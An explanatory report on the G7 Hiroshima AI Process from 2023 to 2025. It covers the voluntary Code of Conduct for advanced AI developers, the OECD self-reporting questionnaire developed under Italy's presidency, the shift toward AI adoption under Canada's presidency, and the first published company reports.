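# How the Hiroshima AI Process fared under the Italian and Canadian G7 presidencies

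## What did Japan leave behind, and how can a G7 initiative outlast its host?

The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7's joint work on advanced artificial intelligence, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems that generate text, images or other content. It began in May 2023 under Japan's presidency, which ended that December. Its best-known product is a voluntary Code of Conduct for the organisations that develop such systems. Italy chaired the G7 in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and each could continue the process, shelve it, or keep citing it without doing any work on it. It can be hard to tell from a summit communiqué alone whether officials are still working on the process or only mentioning it.

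### A club without a staff

The G7 has seven member countries, and the European Union also takes part. Each presidency runs from January to December. *The G7*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the order of rotation as France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada. Japan hosted in 2016 and 2023, so if the order holds, it will next host in 2030.

The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026) describes the group as having "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". No treaty underlies it. The country holding the presidency sets the agenda, hosts the summit and the ministers' meetings, and supplies the resources. The leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, do the preparatory work. Each January the presidency passes to another country. A new host with no interest in an earlier host's project can let it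 lapse by leaving it off the agenda, without having to repeal it or argue against it.

The G7 carries over mostly documents from one year to the next, and some have more authority than others. A leaders' text, which the heads of government agree at a summit, ranks highest because every member has to accept the wording. A ministerial declaration ranks below it but often gives more detail about who should do what next. The relevant declarations here come from the ministers for digital affairs and technology. A chair's statement comes from the host alone and does not commit the other members to its wording.

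The difference showed at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, where the leaders issued no joint statement on the war in Ukraine because the United States wanted weaker language on Russia and Ukraine than the other members did. Canada planned to put the stronger wording into its chair's statement, which "does not require consensus", as Global News reported in *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025). The weight of a G7 statement about AI likewise depends on who had to agree to it.

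None of these texts is law. In *The Group of Seven*, the German Federal Ministry of Health describes G7 decisions as politically influential but not legally binding, and explains that the presidency matters so much because the group lacks fixed structures. Leaders' texts have also become a less reliable place to restate old commitments. The G7 (2023) communiqué from Hiroshima ran to dozens of numbered paragraphs, with room for a line on most of the group's standing work. The summits of 2025 and 2026 both ended without a final joint communiqué, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Leaders instead issued separate statements on chosen subjects, so an initiative that fits none of those subjects can disappear from the leaders' texts without anyone deciding to drop it.

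Some analysts think a permanent staff would help G7 initiatives outlast their hosts. Francis Shin argued in the Atlantic Council's *The G7 needs a permanent secretariat. The 2024 elections cycle demonstrates why* (2024) that a secretariat would give the group an institutional memory and help its policies survive changes of government. Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry also proposed a secretariat in 2025, along with a "troika" of presidencies, according to the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto. The case against a secretariat is that informality is useful. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy concedes that having no secretariat has disadvantages but credits it with letting the group turn quickly to new problems. Japan's year gives some support to both sides, because the G7 went from a first mandate to a finished code in just over five months but then had no staff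 of its own to look after the code.

### Why the OECD matters

The G7 usually gets round this problem by giving the work to an organisation with a permanent office. In this case it chose the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body in Paris. A speaker in the Canadian parliamentary proceedings on openparliament.ca said the G7 "basically mandated others to do things, like the OECD". The best-known example is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The French Foreign Ministry counts it among the G7's concrete achievements, and the OECD says it supported the task force's establishment.

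A closer parallel comes from the same summit as the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 leaders used the next paragraph of their communiqué to endorse a new partnership on "Data Free Flow with Trust", the idea that data should cross borders easily while privacy and security rules still hold. By March 2024, with Italy in the chair, the OECD was already running an expert community for the partnership, so the G7 (2024) digital ministers could ask that community for regular updates.

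The OECD offers staff, a website and a programme of work that does not restart each January. It also had its own AI Principles, on which the 2023 texts build. The G7 eventually placed the Hiroshima AI Process's Reporting Framework with the OECD. The framework is a public questionnaire about the Code of Conduct that opened in February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. OECD officials can keep the questionnaire online and analyse the answers, but they cannot make G7 leaders care about it. An initiative they run may continue for some time after governments lose interest, so the framework's survival is only partial evidence that the political process behind it is still active.

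### From a mandate to a framework, May to December 2023

On 20 May 2023 the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process through a working group, with help from the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative that runs practical AI projects. The mandate was limited to "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year" on topics such as copyright, transparency and disinformation. It did not mention a code of conduct or any work after December.

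The ministers met online on 7 September and, in their interim statement (G7, 2023), extended the discussion to advanced AI systems more broadly. They also welcomed a stocktaking report, the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which presents G7 members' answers to a questionnaire on the opportunities and risks of generative AI. A meeting with outside groups followed in Kyoto in October, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

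On 30 October, two days before the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit opened, the G7 leaders issued the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). In it they welcomed the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The two documents have nearly identical lists of 11 headings. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for companies from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, explains that the principles give the direction and the Code gives the concrete actions.

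The leaders also wanted a wider framework and a work plan by the end of the year. The ministers delivered both in the G7 (2023) statement of 1 December. Their Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework has four parts:

1. the OECD's report on generative AI;
2. the guiding principles, now also in a version for "all AI actors", including those who only use the systems;
3. the Code of Conduct;
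4. project-based cooperation, such as a competition with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO to test ideas against disinformation.

Much of this already existed. The ministers described the principles for all AI actors and the project cooperation as the new elements. On 6 December, the G7 leaders endorsed the package and called it the first successful international framework of its kind (G7, 2023).

The work plan mattered more for what came next. Under Italy's presidency, the G7 ministers planned to seek support from governments outside the group, an effort Japan went on to lead through a Friends Group of supporting countries. They also planned to press developers to commit to the Code, draft a proposal with the OECD for monitoring whether those developers kept to it, continue the joint projects, and create a website listing the organisations that had committed. The plan has no deadlines and assigns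 no item to a particular ministry. Its programme of work covers Italy's year, so it carried the process through one change of host but did not provide for the next.

### What the Code asks of a developer

The 11 actions fall into four rough groups.

| Group | Actions | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | 1, 2, 5, 6 | Test systems and reduce risks before and after release; watch for misuse; write and disclose risk policies; guard models against theft and insiders |
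| Openness | 3, 4, 7 | Publish what systems can and cannot do; share information about incidents; help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks |
| Research and public benefit | 8, 9 | Invest in research that reduces risks; build systems for problems such as climate, health and education |
| Standards and data | 10, 11 | Help develop and adopt international technical standards; manage the quality of training data; protect personal data and intellectual property |

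Action 1 of the G7 Code covers what people now call frontier risks in the most detail. Its list includes offensive cyber capabilities, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The shorter guiding principles have no such list.

Action 3, on public reporting, shows how the Code works in practice. Suppose a company is about to release a major new model. The Code asks it to publish a transparency report, and suggests four kinds of content:

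- details of the evaluations it ran for safety, security and societal risks, and for risks to human rights;
- what the model can do, and the limitations that affect where people should use it;
- an assessment of its effects on safety and society, such as bias or threats to privacy;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses before release.

The company should write this clearly enough for the businesses and people who will use the model, back it with technical documentation, and keep it up to date. The corresponding principle also calls for a report but leaves out the four items, so the Code adds something a company could check itself against. The Code still leaves companies to decide what counts as a "significant" release and when to publish, and it has no standard form that would let readers compare developers' reports.

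If a company publishes nothing, the Code imposes no fine or other consequence. It has no complaints procedure and assigns no body to check compliance. The pressure is reputational, and in late 2023 even that was weak because the public list of committed organisations was still only a plan. Each jurisdiction can take its own approach under the Code, and a government can require the same conduct under its own law. The Code was designed as a stopgap, for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

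Rapson (2024), in *The G7's Response to AI Governance*, judged the framework's binding language "relatively weak" and found transparency reporting and content authentication its most concrete parts. Both judgements seem right, but Rapson's complaint that the framework suggests security controls without specifying them is a little harsh on the Code. Action 6 calls for restricted access to model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), a process for managing vulnerabilities and a programme to detect insider threats, though it sets no standard for how much of each would be enough.

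### The "living document" promise

AI changes quickly, so the list of actions that ministers drew up in 2023 was bound to become outdated. The drafters knew this, and the introduction to the G7 Code describes the 11 actions as "discussed and elaborated as a living document" that builds on the OECD AI Principles. The next paragraph contains a commitment that the document "will be reviewed and updated as necessary", including through consultations with outside groups, so that it stays fit for purpose.

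The G7 guiding principles also use the phrase "living document", and in their statement of 30 October the G7 leaders promised to review both texts. The G7 ministers repeated the promise on 1 December. None of these documents sets a date, an interval between reviews, or a person or body responsible for starting one. The wording "as necessary" leaves the decision to whichever country holds the presidency, and a host that never reviews the Code can say that no update was necessary.

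The phrase "living document" did have some substance at first. Within about a month of publishing the principles for developers, ministers added a twelfth for all AI actors, on digital literacy and the responsible use of advanced systems. The Code itself stayed at 11 actions. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw significant but still unrealised potential in the living-document status. The Code also promised that the G7 would develop proposals for monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and others. That promise was firmer because a later host could hardly claim to have kept it without producing something.

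### Four tests

Four things would show that a process like this is still active, but some can be present without the others. Companies might keep filling in a questionnaire that leaders have forgotten, or leaders might praise a code that no company consults.

1. Leaders name it. This is the easiest test to pass, since sherpas can copy a clause from the previous year. Silence is harder to interpret now that summits may end without a full communiqué, but a process that goes unnamed for several years has probably lost its political backing. In December 2023 the G7 leaders endorsed the process by name and looked forward to advancing it.

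2. Ministers give it work. A declaration that "welcomes" or "recalls" the process does not count. One that sets a task does, and it counts for more if it also says who will do the task and by when. The 2023 work plan had tasks and a partner in the OECD, but no deadlines.

3. Governments or the OECD revise its texts or tools. This is where the living-document promise comes due. A new version of a questionnaire is a real sign of life, though a smaller one than a new version of the Code, because the Code determines what developers should be doing in the first place.

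4. Companies use it. Expressions of support are weak evidence; the G7 ministers welcomed some in December 2023 without saying how many there were. Public reports on how a company applies the Code are better, especially if they come from the developers of the most advanced systems and if those developers keep them current. Best of all would be evidence that a company changed what it does because of the Code, which is also the hardest kind to find, since a company can fill in a report by describing what it was doing anyway.

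## What did Italy do with the process in 2024?

Italy took over the G7 presidency in January 2024 with a work plan that called for a proposal on monitoring the Code of Conduct but set no date. By the end of the year, G7 members had agreed on a questionnaire of 39 questions, which the OECD put online in February 2025. Nobody checks whether the answers are true, though ministers and the OECD have always described the questionnaire as monitoring.

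### From a proposal to a task

In the Code, the G7 had promised proposals for monitoring, and the December work plan passed the job to Italy. In March, the G7 (2024) ministers for industry, technology and digital affairs met in Verona and Trento and adopted a declaration with an annex on the process. In the annex, they planned to "identify, develop, and introduce" monitoring tools, so officials now had to produce something, whereas the work plan had asked only for a proposal. The ministers wanted to foster accountability among developers and to understand "the impact and effectiveness of the Code of Conduct".

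The annex also covers publicity for the Code and joint projects against disinformation, but it does not mention reviewing the Code, despite the promise to keep it a "living document". Ministers set no deadline for the monitoring tool, although in the same declaration they set deadlines for a report on how smaller companies adopt AI and a toolkit for AI in the public sector. Those two projects were probably closer to Italy's interests. The Italian government's *G7* (2024), a notice about the Trento meeting, lists public-sector AI first among the digital priorities and monitoring last.

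The G7's working group on digital and technology matters then asked the OECD to develop the mechanism, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists the 17 organisations in the task force that contributed to the design. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI, and the Italian companies iGenius and Leonardo. A few members came from outside the industry, such as France's national metrology laboratory and the French non-profit SaferAI. Most of the others were companies that might later have to fill in the form.

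Japan meanwhile led the search for support outside the G7. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Friends Group at the OECD on 2 May 2024 with 49 countries and regions (Habuka and Socol de la Osa).

### What the leaders agreed in Apulia

The leaders met in Apulia, in southern Italy, from 13 to 15 June and issued a communiqué. Its AI section, in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has two passages on the process. In the first, the leaders recognise the importance of advancing its outcomes and welcome the Friends Group's support. In the second, they "welcome" their ministers' work on a reporting framework for monitoring the Code and "look forward to" a pilot, with the ministers' October meeting in view. In these statements, the leaders approved work that was already under way. Their only new commitment on the process was to "work towards developing a brand" for organisations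 that take part in the reporting. The commitment is slightly firmer in the preamble, where the leaders say they will "develop a brand".

The leaders made a firmer commitment on AI and jobs. They said they would launch an action plan on AI in the world of work, asked their labour ministers to write it, and listed what it should cover, including workers' rights and retraining.

The leaders also committed to closer coordination between their "institutes and offices focused on AI", a phrase broad enough to cover both the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States and the European Union's AI Office. They aimed to build a shared understanding of risk management and advance international standards. This could have strengthened the Hiroshima AI Process considerably, because a safety institute can test a model itself, whereas the reporting framework relies on what developers say about their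 own tests. But the leaders did not connect the two, and in the communiqué they did not ask the institutes to read or check the companies' reports.

Much of the AI section covers other topics, including the public-sector toolkit, AI in small businesses, competition, and a new AI Hub for Sustainable Development that Italy was setting up with the UN Development Programme. The G7 Research Group's *G7 France* counts 33 technology commitments from the 2024 summit, more than 85% of them on AI. So AI was prominent in Apulia, but the Hiroshima AI Process took up only a few sentences. During the summit, Rapson urged leaders to name the organisations that would carry out their commitments and to fund those commitments. The leaders named the OECD, but the AI section gives no funding amount for this or anything else.

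### Twenty organisations try the draft

The OECD (2024) announced the pilot in July as a first step towards a "robust monitoring mechanism". It ran from 19 July to 6 September (the Italian overview gives the start date as 9 July, probably by mistake). Twenty organisations responded, from five G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and Canada) and five others (Switzerland, Spain, the Netherlands, Israel and Denmark). The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. None came from France or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency.

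G7 members decided to keep the pilot answers confidential so that participants would speak freely. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework*, a report by OECD staff, summarizes the feedback. Participants liked the draft questionnaire's broad coverage and close match with the Code, and several thought it could become an international standard for reporting. Most complaints were about the work of filling it in. The last column below compares the complaints with the final questionnaire and its rules.

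| Complaint | Organisations, out of 20 | Outcome in the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive questions | 14 | Some overlap remained; two questions in the same section ask how the organisation addresses vulnerabilities across the AI lifecycle |
| Too little choice of format, such as bullet points and links | 13 | Organisations can link to supporting material |
| Unclear instructions, including no word limits or examples | 12 | Still no limit on length |
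| Unexplained terms | 9 | Mixed: the OECD defined "advanced AI systems", but asks each organisation how it defines "unreasonable risks" |
| Poor fit with other voluntary schemes | 6 | The OECD says it aligned the framework with several risk management systems |
| Uncertainty about how the OECD would use and share answers | 6 | The OECD publishes every report in full; organisations should leave out confidential information |

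The OECD's definition of "advanced AI systems" would cover almost any AI system, although the drafters wrote the Code for developers of the most advanced ones. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the definition as covering machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or content.

No participant in the published summary asked for outside checks on the answers. This is unsurprising, since the participants were mostly the kind of organisation that would be checked. Four participants worried that public reports might expose commercially sensitive information.

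The OECD presented the results to G7 members on 18 September, and the ministers discussed them in Cernobbio on 15 October. The Trento declaration had set no deadline for the framework. The G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024) set a loose one, saying the ministers would work on the framework "with the aim to advance it by the end of the year". The G7 Italian Presidency's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024) described this as a resolution "to complete and advance" it. Italy was overstating what the other members had signed, but it did get the framework finished. The notice is dated 23 December, eight days before Italy's presidency ended. The OECD published its report on the pilot the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*.

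### The first questionnaire

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* groups its 39 questions into seven sections, and each section heading lists the actions of the Code that it covers.

| Section | Questions | Actions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Managing risks and securing information | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
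| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Governance and incidents | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Labelling AI-generated content | 2 | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research on safety and social risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

The sections cover all 11 actions but don't match them one to one. Action 10, on technical standards, comes up in five sections, while Action 9, on using AI for problems such as climate and health, has its own section. A reader who wants to know whether a company follows a particular action may have to check several sections.

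The first question in section 3 shows the format at its best. It is whether the organisation publishes clear reports on what its advanced systems can do, their limits and their appropriate uses. Follow-up questions cover how often it updates the reports and "How are new significant releases reflected in such reports?" The organisation must then say which kinds of information its public documents include, from a list that closely matches the four kinds of content suggested in Action 3. An outsider could compare such an answer with the organisation's website.

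The treatment of severe risks is much weaker. The questionnaire omits all the frontier risks named in Action 1 of the Code and has only general questions about how an organisation classifies and evaluates risks. A developer could answer all 39 questions without saying whether it tests if its models could help someone build a biological weapon. Careful developers would presumably mention this anyway, but the form makes it hard for readers to spot those that don't.

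### What became of the brand

The brand was meant to help the public recognise organisations that take part in the reporting. Italy seems to have added the idea, since the Code, the December work plan and the Trento declaration don't mention a brand. At Cernobbio the ministers were still "working towards" it, and the December notice leaves it out.

It eventually appeared as a logo and a web page. The OECD's *HAIP Brand* describes the logo as combining a pink cherry blossom for Japan's presidency, an olive tree for Italy's, and roots in the shape of a neural network. The page lists the organisations that have submitted reports. This partly fulfils the plan ministers made in December 2023 for a public list of organisations that had committed to the Code, although the current list also requires a completed report.

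A company is listed if it commits to the Code and answers the questions, regardless of how good its practices are. Under the OECD rules, a listing does not endorse the organisation's practices or certify that it complies with the Code. That disclaimer is sensible, but it means a customer can learn little from the brand except that a report exists. The leaders' preamble had promised a brand to support the implementation of the Code, which sounds like more than that. The OECD has kept both the logo and its explanation for the revised framework.

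### Is self-reporting monitoring?

The OECD (2025) announced the launch of the initiative on 7 February 2025 and said that it "monitors the application" of the Code. Taking part is voluntary, and companies write their own reports, whereas monitoring usually involves someone outside the company looking at what it does. The OECD's staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Under the OECD's rules, they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", and the company attests that its answers are accurate.

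The closest thing to a penalty is removal from the brand page. The OECD may delist an organisation that goes more than a year without submitting a new report, knowingly gives inaccurate information, or acts in a way that does not match its report. Lateness is easy to detect, but the rules don't assign anyone to look for mismatches, which are harder to spot. In practice, it would probably take a journalist, a researcher or a whistleblower to reveal one.

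Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, who work mainly at two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, raise the objection even though they consider the framework a significant advance. They found most of the answers "high-level and difficult to verify", partly because many questions ask whether a company does something without asking how. They warn that the reports may come to look like "one more compliance effort or public relations exercise" unless readers can learn how companies carry out what they describe. They want reports to show which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was and what the review found.

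The OECD and industry defend the framework on other grounds. At the launch, OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann spoke of "transparency, comparable reporting and co-operation". Supporters argue that companies that answer the same questions in public can learn from one another, that customers can compare them, and that a shared format might spare companies from writing a different report for every government. The OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* presents the framework as a way to spread good practice and cut redundant reporting.

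Industry groups liked the same features and wanted to keep the scheme voluntary. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) calls the framework a "promising potential tool" and stresses that companies share information at their own discretion. At Cernobbio, the technology industry's Tech7 (2024) had asked for "co-design" with companies and for common definitions to make national rules more compatible.

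This is a reasonable case for public disclosure, but it does not make the framework a form of monitoring. Even the case for disclosure depends on things Italy did not secure in 2024. The questions are open and have no length limit, which makes answers hard to compare, and no G7 government promised to accept a report in place of its own paperwork. Ministers set two aims in Trento, accountability and understanding the Code's impact. The questionnaire partly serves the first, because others can hold a company to the practices it describes in public. It does much less for the second, since none of the 39 questions asks whether an organisation changed anything because of the Code. The OECD (2026) still used the word "monitoring" for the revised framework, but the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* repeats the rule against verifying substance.

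### How much of this was Italy's doing?

The Code and the promise to monitor it dated from Japan's presidency, and the OECD did most of the technical work. Italy kept the item on the agenda at Trento, Apulia and Cernobbio and got the other members to agree on a text before its term ended. This mattered because a new G7 host can drop a project by not scheduling it. Canada inherited a finished form and an OECD team ready to run it, so it did not have to decide in January 2025 whether to keep negotiating the questions.

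Italy no longer held the G7 presidency by the time of the launch. According to the OECD's *Launch of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), the OECD held the event with the French government around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Thirteen companies had pledged to complete the questionnaire. Seven were Japanese, including Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank, and six were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. No European company had pledged, although Mistral AI, iGenius and Leonardo had sat on the task force. Meta, also a member, had not pledged either. The companies had until 15 April 2025 to submit their first reports.

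## What happened to the process in Canada's year, 2025?

Under Canada's presidency in 2025, the G7 leaders turned to getting governments and small firms to adopt AI, rather than pressing developers to answer the new questionnaire. They kept citing the Hiroshima AI Process, but mainly as a way to make customers trust AI. Meanwhile, the OECD published the first company reports.

### What the leaders agreed in Kananaskis

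The leaders met in Kananaskis, Alberta, from 15 to 17 June. On the last day the G7 (2025) leaders issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity*, with an annex called the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap. The United States endorsed it even though President Donald Trump had left early, according to The Logic's *Trump-less G7 summit produces consensus on AI, quantum and critical minerals*. The leaders made commitments in four areas:

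- **Public services:** Canada launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge", with workshops on the obstacles to using AI in government. A new G7 AI Network would share tools between members.
- **Small firms:** Members would keep funding adoption programmes, exchange skilled workers and publish a "blueprint" of policies and case studies.
- **Energy:** Ministers had to deliver a workplan on AI and energy before the end of the year.
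- **Developing countries:** Members would help partners get computing infrastructure, skills and locally led projects.

The leaders named the process five times, twice in the statement and three times in the annex.

| Place | What the leaders wrote | What someone had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, on small firms | Tools to build trust in AI adoption would draw on the process's outcomes | Develop tools, of no stated kind |
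| Statement, on developing countries | The Friends Group is one of several initiatives through which members would align their efforts | Coordinate |
| Annex, on trust | Members would build on progress under Japan and Italy | Turn principles into "concrete tools" for small firms |
| Annex, on trust | Work on the problems of deploying AI would be "aligned with" the process | Consult firms, developers and standards bodies |
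| Annex, last line | Members would "raise awareness" of the Reporting Framework | Publicise it |

The Code of Conduct appears only in that last line, as part of the Reporting Framework's full name. The leaders did not urge developers to follow the Code or submit reports, and did not mention the reports the OECD had published a few weeks earlier. They set a deadline for the energy workplan but not for anything connected with the process. The summit summary that Canada's Prime Minister published has one line on AI adoption and does not name the process.

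### From "safe" to "responsible"

The leaders wrote of "human-centric, safe, secure and trustworthy AI" in Apulia in 2024, but of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" in Kananaskis in 2025. The word "safe" now appears only in the title of a 2024 action plan on AI at work, which the leaders cite. The ministers used the new wording again in December, so it was not a one-off drafting error.

The change in wording matters, even though the terms overlap. People usually call an AI system safe if it does not cause serious harm, and secure if attackers cannot steal or subvert it. "Responsible" describes how people behave, which can include testing a model for dangerous abilities but doesn't specify any test. The leaders also added that AI should promote "our national security". That could cover the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, which Action 1 of the Code lists, but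 the leaders didn't mention either.

### What 47 commitments amount to

By one measure, AI had never mattered more to the G7 than it did in 2025. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025), a paper for the G7 Research Group, lists every AI commitment that leaders have made at their summits. The last column of the table below sorts those commitments by whether they concern the Hiroshima process.

| Summit | All commitments | On AI | On the Hiroshima AI Process |
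|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 653 | 6 | 1, which set it up |
| Apulia, 2024 | 465 | 25 | 2, both on the brand |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 148 | 47 | 5 |

AI's share of all commitments rose from under 1% to about a third, so the leaders clearly gave the subject more attention. But the count doesn't measure a commitment's importance. "We will power AI now and into the future" counts as one commitment, as does the order to deliver an energy workplan by December. The single commitment from Hiroshima led to the principles, the Code and everything that followed, while one of the five from Kananaskis only mentions the Friends Group in a list. The count also leaves out most of what the leaders wrote in Apulia about the Reporting Framework, because they "welcomed" that work without promising anything new.

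The G7 Research Group puts average compliance with the Kananaskis commitments on AI, quantum and digital technology at 91%, and American compliance at 84%. Governments seem to keep these promises, but a promise to raise awareness is easy to keep, and a high average across three subjects is weak evidence of how the Hiroshima process itself fared.

### A break with the past?

Shamir and Khullar (2025), two analysts at the research institute RAND Europe, found in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the governance of leading models was "mostly absent" from the discussions, even though the G7 had pioneered voluntary guidelines for them. They wanted joint research on how to evaluate models and coordinated company disclosure that would build on the Code. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, pointed out that the word "safety"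 appears nowhere in the statement and called it a "significant pivot" towards AI's benefits.

Others saw the text as the next stage of the same work. *G7 leaders reaffirm support for responsible AI deployment*, by the Canadian law firm MLT Aikins, says the leaders reaffirmed a commitment to responsible innovation. *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity*, by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, describes the summit as a shift from broad declarations to more concrete action. Kirton presents 2025 as a continuation of Canadian leadership on AI, but says Canada "deliberately shifted" the emphasis from risks to rewards.

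The critics are right about the content. By Kirton's count, eight of the 47 commitments mention risks, but several of those state only that AI should mitigate "negative externalities". None concerns the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models, which were a main reason for having a Code. The case for continuity is stronger on adoption. Italy had already put small firms and public-sector AI on the agenda in 2024, and the Canadian roadmap builds explicitly on an Italian report about small firms.

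Kraus attributes much of the change to the new American administration. Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, had said the Code was "built heavily upon" promises that companies made to that White House, a link unlikely to appeal to the Trump administration. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". In July, the administration used its AI Action Plan to attack "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". Canada also had reason to avoid a fight. The Associated Press, in a headline published in Fortune, described the leaders as focused on "not riling" Trump, and Global News reported that French President Emmanuel Macron praised Prime Minister Mark Carney for holding the group together.

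Trump's presence alone doesn't explain the change, though. He also attended Canada's previous summit, in Charlevoix in 2018, where the leaders made 24 commitments on AI, 21 of which Kirton classes as dealing with risks. Kraus also points to causes that predate Trump's return. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral AI. Shamir and Khullar suggest that rapid progress in AI had itself pushed governments to compete for its benefits.

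Canada had its own reasons to favour adoption. Evan Solomon, its AI minister, later praised the year's work for small firms as "concrete tools to help businesses compete", according to The Quantum Insider's *Canada, G7 Advance Quantum, AI and Digital Infrastructure Cooperation in Montréal Talks* (2025). These priorities and Italy's groundwork probably explain the content of the leaders' statement, though the change in Washington is the most likely explanation for its omissions. But Kraus infers American influence from public positions rather than an account of the negotiations, so it is unclear who dropped the word "safe".

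### A toolkit for small firms

The main new product of the process in 2025 was advice for companies that use AI. On 24 July officials held an online workshop on how the process could support trustworthy adoption of AI. The workshop and a follow-up survey drew more than 260 participants from 26 countries. The result was the G7's *Toolkit for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises (SMEs) Deploying Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers firms with fewer than 250 employees.

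Participants most often named three of the guiding principles as hard for small firms to apply: managing risks before and during use (Principle 1), finding and fixing problems after release (Principle 2), and adopting technical standards (Principle 10). For each, the toolkit describes something a small firm could do. Suppose a shop installs a customer-service chatbot. Under Principle 1, the owner should think about what could go wrong and, if the risk is high, buy from a supplier that has tested its system. Under Principle 2, staff should monitor the chatbot's replies, and may need the developer's help if it keeps giving customers wrong information. Under Principle 10, the owner could choose a supplier whose products meet AI standards.

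The rest is mostly a guide to existing resources, such as Canada's list of approved AI suppliers, the international standard for AI management systems and the OECD's database of AI incidents. It also recommends reading the published company reports to learn how others handle risk.

This advice is sensible, and it brings the process to businesses that are unlikely to read a code for frontier developers. But the toolkit builds on the 11 principles for organisations that *develop* advanced AI and doesn't mention the later version for all AI actors, which would have suited a shop with a chatbot much better. The toolkit also leaves the Code's guidance for developers unchanged.

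### What the ministers did in Montréal

Solomon and Industry Minister Mélanie Joly hosted the G7 ministers for industry, digital affairs and technology in Montréal on 8 and 9 December, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. In their declaration of 9 December (G7, 2025), the ministers said they had "built on the outcomes" of the process through consultation and the toolkit. They recognised the Reporting Framework's role in building trust and "the interest in its continued uptake", but did not ask any company to adopt it.

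The ministers did encourage the OECD to "explore opportunities to facilitate participation" by writing guidance that helps people understand the published reports. This kept the framework on their agenda, but it was much weaker than the ministers' plan in Trento to develop and introduce a monitoring tool. It had no deadline, and the OECD could satisfy it by exploring opportunities without acting on them. The ministers also didn't mention reviewing the Code, which was by then two years old.

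Canada's adoption agenda fared better. Energy ministers had already agreed on the AI workplan in Toronto at the end of October, two months before it was due. The AI network for governments was running. G7 ministers issued a separate statement on the blueprint for small firms (G7, 2025), and it supports toolkits based on the process, as PYMNTS reported. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap* shows the same imbalance. Under the commitment on AI readiness, it lists programmes from every G7 member and the EU, including 174 million Canadian dollars over three years for adoption in Canada. Under trust-building, it has one paragraph on work that Canada's presidency led or supported, which mentions no funding.

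### Who filed the first reports

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*, or at the beginning of May, according to Bogen and colleagues. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the organisations:

- **Japan (7):** Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank
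- **United States (6):** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and West Lake, a small research and education service
- **Germany (2):** Data Privacy and AI, and KYP.ai
- **Elsewhere (4):** TELUS (Canada), AI21 Labs (Israel), MGOIT (Romania) and Fayston Preparatory School (South Korea)

The OECD defines advanced AI developers so broadly that its list includes a school, but the list also includes several of the companies that mattered most. Amazon had pledged to report but missed the first round.

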